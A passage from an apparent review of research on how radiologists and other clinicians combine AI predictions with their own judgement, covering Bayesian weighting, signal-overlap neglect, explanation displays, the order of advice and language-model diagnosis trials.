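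The effect also depended on the radiologists' unaided answers. The AI helped when those answers were uncertain, but made them worse when the radiologists had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence than the one found by sorting cases by the AI's prediction. Any two readings of the same X-ray differ a little, so a radiologist whose unaided answer happened to be unusually good will tend to do worse the next time, with or without AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction stays the same between readings.

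### Odds and likelihood ratios

To judge whether radiologists gave the AI the right weight, the researchers needed a rule for combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own assessment. The rule is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of disease is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and a 50% chance is odds of 1.

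New evidence multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio. For an AI prediction, this ratio is how often the AI makes that prediction for patients with the disease, divided by how often it does so for patients without the disease. The prediction is evidence for disease if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1.

The likelihood ratio depends on the base rate as well as the AI's prediction. If 15% of patients have a finding, the starting odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A well-calibrated AI prediction of 61% corresponds to odds of about 1.6, roughly nine times the starting odds, so its likelihood ratio is about 9. A prediction of 30% has a ratio of about 2.4, so it should make someone who knows only the base rate more suspicious, even though the finding is still probably absent.

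Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an airspace opacity at 20% and then sees an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the new odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to attach a weight to each piece of evidence. Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's aided answer as

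log(aided odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the correct likelihood ratio. If *b* is 0, the AI has no influence. If *d* is below 1, the radiologist's own opinion moves towards 50%, whatever the AI predicts. Automation neglect here means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means that *b* is larger than *d*.

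The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In the example, raising the radiologist's own odds of 0.25 to the power 0.88 gives 0.30, and raising the AI's ratio of 9 to the power 0.26 gives 1.77. Multiplying the results gives odds of 0.52, so a radiologist with these estimated values would report a probability of about 34% when the evidence justifies 69%.

### When the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's

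So far, the radiologist's only error has been too much caution. But the 69% is correct only if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, and both were looking at the same image.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, every X-ray shows a similar faint patch. The radiologist has noticed it and puts the chance of a true opacity at 20%, which is correct because 20 of the patients have one. The AI gives a prediction of 61% to 8 of the 20 patients with an opacity (40%) and to 40 of the 80 without one (50%). The likelihood ratio for that prediction within this group is therefore 40%/50%, or 0.8. Of the 48 patients with a 61% prediction, 8 have an opacity, so the correct probability for these patients is 17%.

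The same prediction can have a ratio of 9 among all patients and 0.8 among patients with the patch. Most healthy people have clear lungs and get low predictions, so among all patients a prediction of 61% is evidence of an opacity. But the radiologist has already taken the patch into account. Among patients who have it, a true opacity usually gets a prediction well above 61%, so 61% is slight evidence against one.

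| | Likelihood ratio used | Answer, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, independent evidence | 9 | 69% |
| Fitted radiologist | 9 | 34% |
| Bayes' rule, overlapping evidence | 0.8 | 17% |

A radiologist who reports 34% in this situation has moved the wrong way by counting the patch twice, an example of signal dependence neglect.

The mistake can change what happens to the patient. From the radiologists' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical participant treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. On that weighting, follow-up is worthwhile once the odds of disease exceed 0.5 (a probability of 33%). The radiologist in the example would not have recommended follow-up at 20% and still should not at 17%, but does recommend it at 34%.

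### Why underweighting alone could not cause the harm

If the radiologist instead uses the correct likelihood ratio and keeps full weight on their own opinion (*d* = 1), but gives the AI a weight between 0 and 1, their probability moves in the right direction but not far enough.

If this smaller update takes them over the 33% threshold, the full update would have done so too. Every decision that the AI changes is therefore one that Bayes' rule would also have changed. With independent evidence and a ratio of 9, a radiologist with *b* = 0.26 goes from 20% to 31% and still does not recommend follow-up. The correct probability is 69%, so they lose the benefit of the AI, but they are no worse off than without it. With a ratio of 20, they reach 35% and recommend follow-up, as they would at the correct probability of 83%.

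Overweighting the AI's evidence, however, can lead to a wrong decision. If the correct likelihood ratio is 1.5, the probability should rise from 20% to 27%. A radiologist who counts the evidence twice (*b* = 2) raises it to 36% and crosses the threshold by mistake.

So a radiologist whose only fault was giving the AI too little weight would, on average, do at least as well with AI as without it for every kind of case. The participants did worse with AI than without it when the AI was uncertain, so giving it too little weight cannot alone explain their results.

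The proof holds only if *d* is exactly 1, and the estimate was 0.88. At 0.88, an uninformative AI prediction, with a ratio of 1, would still raise a radiologist's probability from 20% to 23%, or from 5% to 7%. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to apply. The shift is small, but it raises the low probabilities that radiologists give when they are confident a finding is absent. Most of the findings were absent, so the shift could account for a little of the harm.

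### Testing the explanation

No one can observe everything a radiologist notices in an image, so it is difficult to calculate how much the AI adds. As a substitute for those observations, the researchers used the probabilities that the same radiologist had given without AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from those probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then estimated the correct likelihood ratio for each case by comparing the model's prediction with the radiologist's unaided probability.

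This works only if the unaided probabilities capture everything that the radiologist and the AI both picked up from the image. Two radiologists can both report 20% for different reasons, so the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. It is more plausible when the statistical model includes a radiologist's probabilities for all the findings, not just the one in question.

The researchers used these ratios to fit three versions of the equation to the answers from designs 2 and 3, then compared how well each version fit. The *J*-statistic in the table measures how much of the pattern a version should have explained is still in its errors, so lower is better.

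| How radiologists treat the AI's prediction | *b* | *d* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of what they have seen | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version, in which radiologists neglect the overlap, fits much better than either alternative (*p* < 0.001 for both comparisons).

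It is also the only one that reproduces the puzzling result. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their probability estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. With a base rate of 15%, a radiologist who treats a prediction of 30% as independent of their own reading will take it as evidence of disease. But the prediction may be mildly reassuring if the radiologist has already seen whatever prompted it.

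The researchers then sorted the readings by what neglecting the overlap would do to the AI's likelihood ratio.

| Effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, evidence not overstated | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, evidence overstated | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

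Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to +0.2 points, which matches the absence of an average effect. The Bayesian changes add up to −7.7 points, so the radiologists missed an opportunity to reduce their average error by about a third.

The changes in the third column have the signs the theory predicts, but their sizes match it less well. In the first row, for example, the fitted equation predicts an improvement of only 1.8 points. Because this sorting again depends on the radiologist's unaided answer, chance differences between readings may have enlarged the observed changes.

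Another difficulty is that a radiologist's measured error can rise when they move correctly towards an uncertain prediction. If three of ten similar patients have the finding, a radiologist who gives each patient a 10% probability has an average error of 34 points, while one who correctly gives each 30% has an average error of 42. But the measure alone cannot explain the harm, because Agarwal and colleagues scored their Bayesian reader in the same way, and that reader improved in the cases where the real radiologists got worse.

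Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a very low probability that a finding was present. This does not fit a simpler explanation the study also considered, in which radiologists raise their probabilities when the AI gives a high one but never lower them, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed finding.

The evidence that radiologists neglect overlap is stronger than the evidence for how much they underweight the AI. The estimate of 0.26 takes their percentages at face value, but people use probability scales differently. The condition may be present as often when one radiologist says "20%" as when another says "40%". When the researchers first converted each unaided answer into how often the condition was present after such answers, the estimates became *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. By these estimates, radiologists gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own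 opinion. Starting from a true 20%, the radiologist in the worked example would report about 61% instead of 34%. All three versions of the equation fitted worse after this conversion, but the one with neglected overlap still fitted clearly best.

A radiologist who knows that the AI's opinion overlaps with their own, but can't tell by how much in a particular case, might also reasonably discount every AI prediction. In a simple model with normally distributed evidence, an equally accurate AI and radiologist should get equal weights, both below 1. Since CheXpert was more accurate than most participants, most of them would still underweight the AI if they gave it 0.26 and their own judgement 0.88. Weights of 0.60 and 0.64 would be a much smaller mistake.

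### Which radiologists benefited

About 48% of the radiologists in the belief analysis were, on average, more accurate with AI than without it. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could offer the AI only to them.

In a separate analysis of 140 of the radiologists, published in 2024, the same team and two further co-authors tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. None of these factors did, either separately or together. In the smaller studies described earlier, trainees seemed to gain more than experts or to suffer more from wrong advice. This larger sample does not support using seniority as a guide, at least for this model and these findings.

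Radiologists' unaided accuracy did not reliably predict how much they benefited from AI either. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more when the researchers used the same cases to measure skill and improvement, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can create a misleading relationship because bad luck on the unaided cases both lowers a radiologist's measured skill and inflates their measured improvement with AI.

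The AI's accuracy mattered more than any of these traits. Across 15 findings, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average probability. It rose by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80 points, though such errors were very rare. The harm resembles that in the planted-error experiments, but here the model made the errors itself. Overestimates generally harmed radiologists' accuracy more than underestimates of the same size.

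In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, or how well they judged their own accuracy. If two radiologists are both right about 90% of the time, one whose confidence averages 88% is better calibrated than one whose confidence averages 75%, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points rather than 15.

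Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those with better calibration gained more from AI. Each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra 0.49 percentage points of improvement (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). Among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate ones gained more, by 0.69 points per standard deviation. Both results make intuitive sense, because a less accurate radiologist has more errors for the AI to correct, and one who knows how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to it.

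This finding is hard to use, however, because calibration on its own had no relationship with improvement (−0.01 points per standard deviation). This is most likely because the better-calibrated radiologists were also more accurate, and so had less to gain. Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between calibration and accuracy. A hospital that offered AI to its best-calibrated radiologists would therefore not get a larger average gain than one that chose at random. To gain from selecting on calibration, it would have to compare radiologists of equal accuracy, and even then the expected difference would be about one decision in 200.

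The result is also statistically fragile. It was not significant in design 1 or design 2 alone, or when Martin used a finer measure of calibration that compares stated probabilities with outcomes at each level of the scale. Martin also did not pre-register the analysis (publish a plan for it beforehand). But the effect was in the same direction in every variation, and it agrees with an earlier experiment by Martin and colleagues in which members of the public judged people's ages from photographs. It is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

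Martin also reports that radiologists were correct on 90.6% of findings with AI and 90.1% without it. This small gain is compatible with the zero effect that Agarwal and colleagues found. Martin's figures cover 15 findings instead of two, and most of the 15 are absent in most patients. The figures count only whether an answer fell on the correct side of 50%. Part of the gain also comes from design 3, where radiologists had always read the case once before reading it with AI.

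### Objections to the experiment

CheXpert dates from 2019, and current commercial models are more accurate. A better model would make fewer of the uncertain predictions that made radiologists less accurate, so radiologists might well gain from it on average. They would still have to account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, which may grow as models start to use clinical notes and earlier images. Giving the AI too little weight would also do more harm, because radiologists would be disregarding more good advice. CheXpert gave only percentages, with no mark on the image. A mark might at least show radiologists that the AI was responding to a patch they had already noticed.

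The choice of reference standard matters most for the claim that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the consensus of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of them, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. This alternative probably overstates the radiologists' accuracy, because it gives them credit for any habits they share. The specialists are the better standard, but the 78% figure still partly reflects how closely the AI agreed with five specialists at one hospital.

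The finding that AI brought no average benefit depends less on the panel. Judged against the participants' consensus, radiologists did slightly worse with AI, by 0.8 or 1.9 points. Judged against the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict, they did slightly better, by 0.6 points. Correct use of the predictions would have produced an improvement of almost 8 points, far more than under any of these standards.

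Another objection is that the radiologists had too little time to get used to the AI. Those in design 1 read only 30 patients with it, and no radiologist in the experiment found out afterwards which predictions had been right. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, found that radiologists who used an AI routinely in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have become better at judging the AI's findings or may have checked them less carefully, so this does not show that experience corrects the errors seen in the experiment. Practice without feedback apparently does not correct them, since the radiologists in design 2 read 120 X-rays with AI over four sessions and its effect on their accuracy did not change noticeably from one session to the next.

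The experiment's most important limitation is probably that it cannot show how well radiologists would combine the evidence after a year of being told the outcome. The participants had a general description of the AI's accuracy and 50 examples. A radiologist can learn from feedback that an AI is right 85% of the time, but learning what a 61% prediction adds when they have already seen a faint patch is much harder, because it requires feedback on many similar cases.

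The researchers registered the experiment and its main comparisons in advance, but not the belief model or the tests that favoured neglected overlap, so they could have tried several equations and reported the one that worked best. Two checks make this less worrying. Their registered plan covered every finding with an AI prediction, and when they fitted the equation to all of them, neglected overlap again gave the best fit, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1.07. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used a different statistical method to estimate how much the AI added and reached the same two conclusions. Both checks use the same radiologists and patients, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

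The main comparisons use the radiologists' recorded answers directly, without the belief model. They show that AI predictions brought no average gain, that confident negative predictions helped, and that uncertain ones did harm. The researchers also calculated a delegation rule directly from these answers, and it rarely assigns a case to a radiologist with AI.

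## Experiments on explanations, uncertainty displays and the order of advice

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw the AI's percentages but not what in the image had led to them. Showing clinicians more information with the AI's advice, or showing the advice later, might help them catch the AI's errors. Researchers test this by keeping the advice the same and varying how or when clinicians see it.

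A new display can make clinicians follow the AI more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose that when the AI disagrees with them, clinicians adopt 40% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. A display that raises these rates to 50% and 40% will improve average accuracy if the AI is right in most of these disagreements, but the AI's errors will also do more harm because clinicians will follow more of them. A display that helps clinicians recognise errors would lower the 30% rate without lowering the 40% rate.

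### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. In principle, a clinician who sees that the model relied on something irrelevant can disregard the prediction. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a 2023 *JAMA* study, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

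The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read vignettes of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

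The first two vignettes included no AI predictions. Six more did, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition.

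| Advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without heatmaps, the biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, almost four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have helped. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave a loss of about four. With the standard model, heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

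The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. To avoid this, a clinician had to understand the heatmap's colours, notice that the highlighted area was unrelated to the disease and conclude that the prediction was worthless for that patient. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, so they may have mistaken a strange heatmap for a technical quirk. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to look obviously wrong and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the predictions.

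Clinicians who recognized that the model was flawed still had to make a diagnosis, and the heatmap did not provide a better one. They also had to disregard a prediction they had already read.

This was a fairly easy test for heatmaps, because the models relied on the wrong parts of the image. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. If a model misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia, its heatmap may still correctly highlight the lungs. However, the participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better, and the online survey always presented the unaided vignettes first.

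### Boxes and marks on the image

A box around the suspicious region is easier to read than a heatmap. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared such boxes, a "local" explanation, with "global" explanations, which show similar images from earlier cases. In the study, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*), and 132 of the physicians were radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*).

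Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians agreed with the AI more often, and spent less time considering its advice, when it explained the advice by drawing a box than when it showed similar images. Boxes also led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right. But physicians trusted boxes more quickly even when the advice was wrong, so they may sometimes have decided too quickly to catch an error. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the AI, which suggests that they did not notice its influence. Explanations did not protect the antidepressant prescribers in Jacobs's experiment from wrong advice either.

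The simulated AI also showed a confidence level, either 65–79% or 80–94%. Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* reports that less confident advice came with less precise boxes or less typical example images. This is realistic, but the experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the stated confidence from that of a vaguer explanation.

Marks on the image may be most useful where clinicians tend to ignore good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. In separate sessions, the participants read every scan without AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

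Rejecting right advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did. But Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases, so participants had four chances to reject right advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. Clinicians may therefore still have handled each wrong recommendation worse than each right one, even though ignoring the AI caused a larger total loss.

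The marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. The study's abstract does not describe them as helping participants recognize wrong advice. When the AI was correct and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the unaided odds (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If unaided accuracy were 80%, this would raise it to 88%. Because the comparison is with no AI, the gain includes the benefit of the prediction as well as the marks. Reading took 1.8 seconds less per scan with correct, marked advice than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

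*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth. Neither form of AI advice improved accuracy, which was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with marks on the image and 84.4% with written recommendations. The differences were not statistically significant, so the article's title overstates the evidence.

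Students who saw marks agreed significantly more with wrong advice on some difficult cases, such as one involving tooth 18. This fits the idea that marks make novices more trusting, but it is weak evidence because a few cases can stand out by chance when researchers look at many.

Once clinicians have the prediction, explaining it usually adds little to their average accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRIs were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, predictions cut ten sonographers' average error in estimating fetal age from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and explanations did not significantly reduce it further. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted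 decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 comparisons and found that explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI system more when it provided explanations. But Nagendran's experiment suggested that what clinicians say about explanations poorly predicts how explanations affect their decisions.

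### Different ways of showing the same prediction

A model's output can take several forms even without an explanation. Philipp Tschandl and colleagues compared some of them in a 2020 *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesions. According to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, clinicians saw a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar images the model had retrieved, depending on the experimental condition. Probabilities for each diagnosis helped more than similar images did. One likely reason is that the probabilities bear directly on the diagnosis, whereas clinicians have to compare similar images with the lesion themselves. When the researchers tested a faulty model, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

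*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for correct and incorrect advice. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas. They received advice on either their first or their second judgment of each image, and the advice was correct for 10 of the 12 images. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

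| What the AI showed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding written reasons improved results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. Written reasons therefore gave better results on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3).

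In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct. An AI prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7 points. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the version in *Nature Medicine*, reports that the physicians performed best without an explanation. They did on average, but the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from 21 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4 points in favour of written reasons.

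Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the physicians resilient. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before.

The same problem affects the study's count of "deferential" participants, those who got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. The study also found more deferential participants among medical students than among physicians, but weaker diagnostic skill alone could produce such a difference.

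With written reasons from the AI, however, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. This could help a physician decide when to ask for a second opinion, although the experiment did not test that.

### Asking for the clinician's answer first

Clinicians may be less likely to anchor on an AI's answer if they commit to their own first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

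The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, and where the reference standard is therefore most reliable, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to have lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, answering first improves average accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. Both differences are uncertain, since one of the accuracy figures used to calculate them, the 66%, has a standard error of four points on its own.

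Committing to their own judgment before seeing the AI's therefore protected the radiologists from its errors mainly by making them ignore it. Overall accuracy was 91% when the AI's advice was shown immediately and 90% when it was shown later. Both figures are below the 93% that a radiologist would have scored by calling every finding absent, since only 7% of the findings were present.

The experiment also tested for irrational influence. Radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle appeared when it reached 60%. The triangle itself carries almost no information, because a finding at 61% is barely more likely than one at 59%. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it. The gap was 11 points in the other group, who had given nearly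 all their answers before any triangle appeared. Their gap must mostly reflect differences between the findings, so the triangle's own effect was probably closer to 13 points. The effect was concentrated in findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

Asking radiologists to answer before they saw the AI's advice added no measurable time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Radiologists who answered first still rated the AI lower for speed, and they found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just finished.

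Results from other studies differ on how firmly clinicians hold to a first answer. The radiologists in Pesapane's mammography experiment often changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice, perhaps because moving one BI-RADS category is easier to accept than reversing a yes-or-no finding. The veterinary radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider for each image.

The order of advice made no significant difference to final accuracy among Xu's primary care physicians. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals all answered before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose by only two points, and ignoring the AI was more common and more damaging than wrongly following it. Asking for a first answer therefore makes most sense where the AI is unreliable, or where a hospital wants a record of the clinician's independent opinion.

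### Models that flag their own unreliable outputs

All the displays described so far leave clinicians to work out which predictions to distrust. Developers can also estimate which predictions are unreliable, for example by training several networks and checking whether they agree. Fogliato's AI averaged the outputs of eight networks but did not show radiologists how much those outputs differed.

Suppose all eight networks put the probability of cancer on one mammogram between 45% and 55%, while on another, four put it at 10% and four at 90%. The average is about 50% for both. But the prediction for the second mammogram depends heavily on which network the developers use, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to read such an image. Developers can use past cases with known outcomes to measure how often predictions were right at each average and level of agreement. If 99%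 of patients with a low average and close agreement did not have cancer, the software can label similar results as reliable negatives.

This method fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Eight networks trained on records that linked old age with pneumonia would probably all learn the link, and their agreement would make a biased prediction look reliable.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The framework sorts a mammography model's predictions into three zones: positive predictions it marks as reliable, negative predictions it marks as reliable, and the rest, for which it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. This advice addresses a problem seen in Agarwal's experiment,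 where radiologists did worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain.

The researchers tested the framework on both images and readers. In the table, negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are correct.

| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with reliability zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, AUC and the share of positive readings that were correct did not differ significantly. The gain in sensitivity is very large, but Bahl calls for larger reader studies. The three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 correct readings out of 60, so the sample may have been small.

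The sample must have contained a high proportion of cancers, because a third of the unaided readers' negative readings were wrong. At a screening rate of 4 cancers per 1,000 women, readers who missed 38% of cancers would miss about 1.5 per 1,000 women, and more than 99% of their negative readings would be correct. The improvement in negative predictive value would therefore be tiny in a real screening programme.

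The sensitivity figures suggest that either the AI put most cancers in the reliable positive zone or the word "uncertain" made readers more suspicious than they would have been alone. Readers missed 38% of cancers unaided but only 5% with the framework. If they had relied on their own judgement in the uncertain zone and missed 38% of the cancers there, that zone could have contained at most 13% of all cancers.

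Hall gives no reading times and no separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Those results matter most for wrong predictions that the framework marks as reliable, because a radiologist who has learned to be sceptical only of predictions marked uncertain may be less likely to catch a cancer that the software has labelled a reliable negative.

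## Randomised studies of doctors using language models

Mammography software gives every radiologist the same output for the same image, but a large language model, a system trained on text that replies to whatever the user types, can give doctors different advice about the same patient. One doctor may paste in the whole case and ask for likely diagnoses, while another asks only whether the rash fits lupus and may never read about the disease at the top of the first doctor's list. The accuracy of the advice, *a* in the break-even formula, therefore depends partly on what the doctor asks.

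Doctors can also reveal their own opinion in the question they ask a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this can make the model's advice better or worse. If a doctor mentions that they suspect pneumonia and the model gives the same diagnosis, its answer is weaker evidence than the same answer from a model that received only the facts. The overlap problem from Agarwal's experiment is stronger here because the doctor's judgement is part of the model's input.

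A language model's reply also includes reasons. A wrong answer may contain several true statements about the disease and only one false step, and be written as fluently as a right one. As with treatment advice, a doctor can accept part of a reply and reject the rest, so most researchers score the doctor's whole answer instead of counting how often the doctor overrides the model.

### Diagnosis

On average, doctors diagnose slightly better with a language model than without one. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 42 studies up to June 2026. The pooled effect was *g* = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), which means the average doctor with a model would outscore about 59% of doctors without one. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases.

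An early trial that found almost no benefit prompted much of this research. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 US physicians in late 2023. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4's training data could not have included them.

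For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders did not know which group a physician was in. They gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two for the supporting and opposing findings. They gave the final diagnosis two points if it was the best answer and one if it was plausible or too vague, and each next step up to two points. The score was the percentage of available points.

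The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 three times themselves, and its median score was 92%.

The doctors may never have seen the excellent advice that the researchers got from the model. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and submitted each case in full with all the questions, whereas the doctors had no training in writing prompts and could use the chatbot as they liked. The scoring grid also favours complete answers, which are easy for a model to write but demanding for a doctor with an hour for six cases. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and dismissal of correct suggestions. It is therefore unclear whether the doctors should have deferred to the model more often or asked it better questions.

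A newer trial gives some support to the second explanation. For *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with doctors on diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with this tool than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The trial did not compare the tool with ordinary GPT-4, so the improvement over the 2024 result could also come from different doctors or cases.

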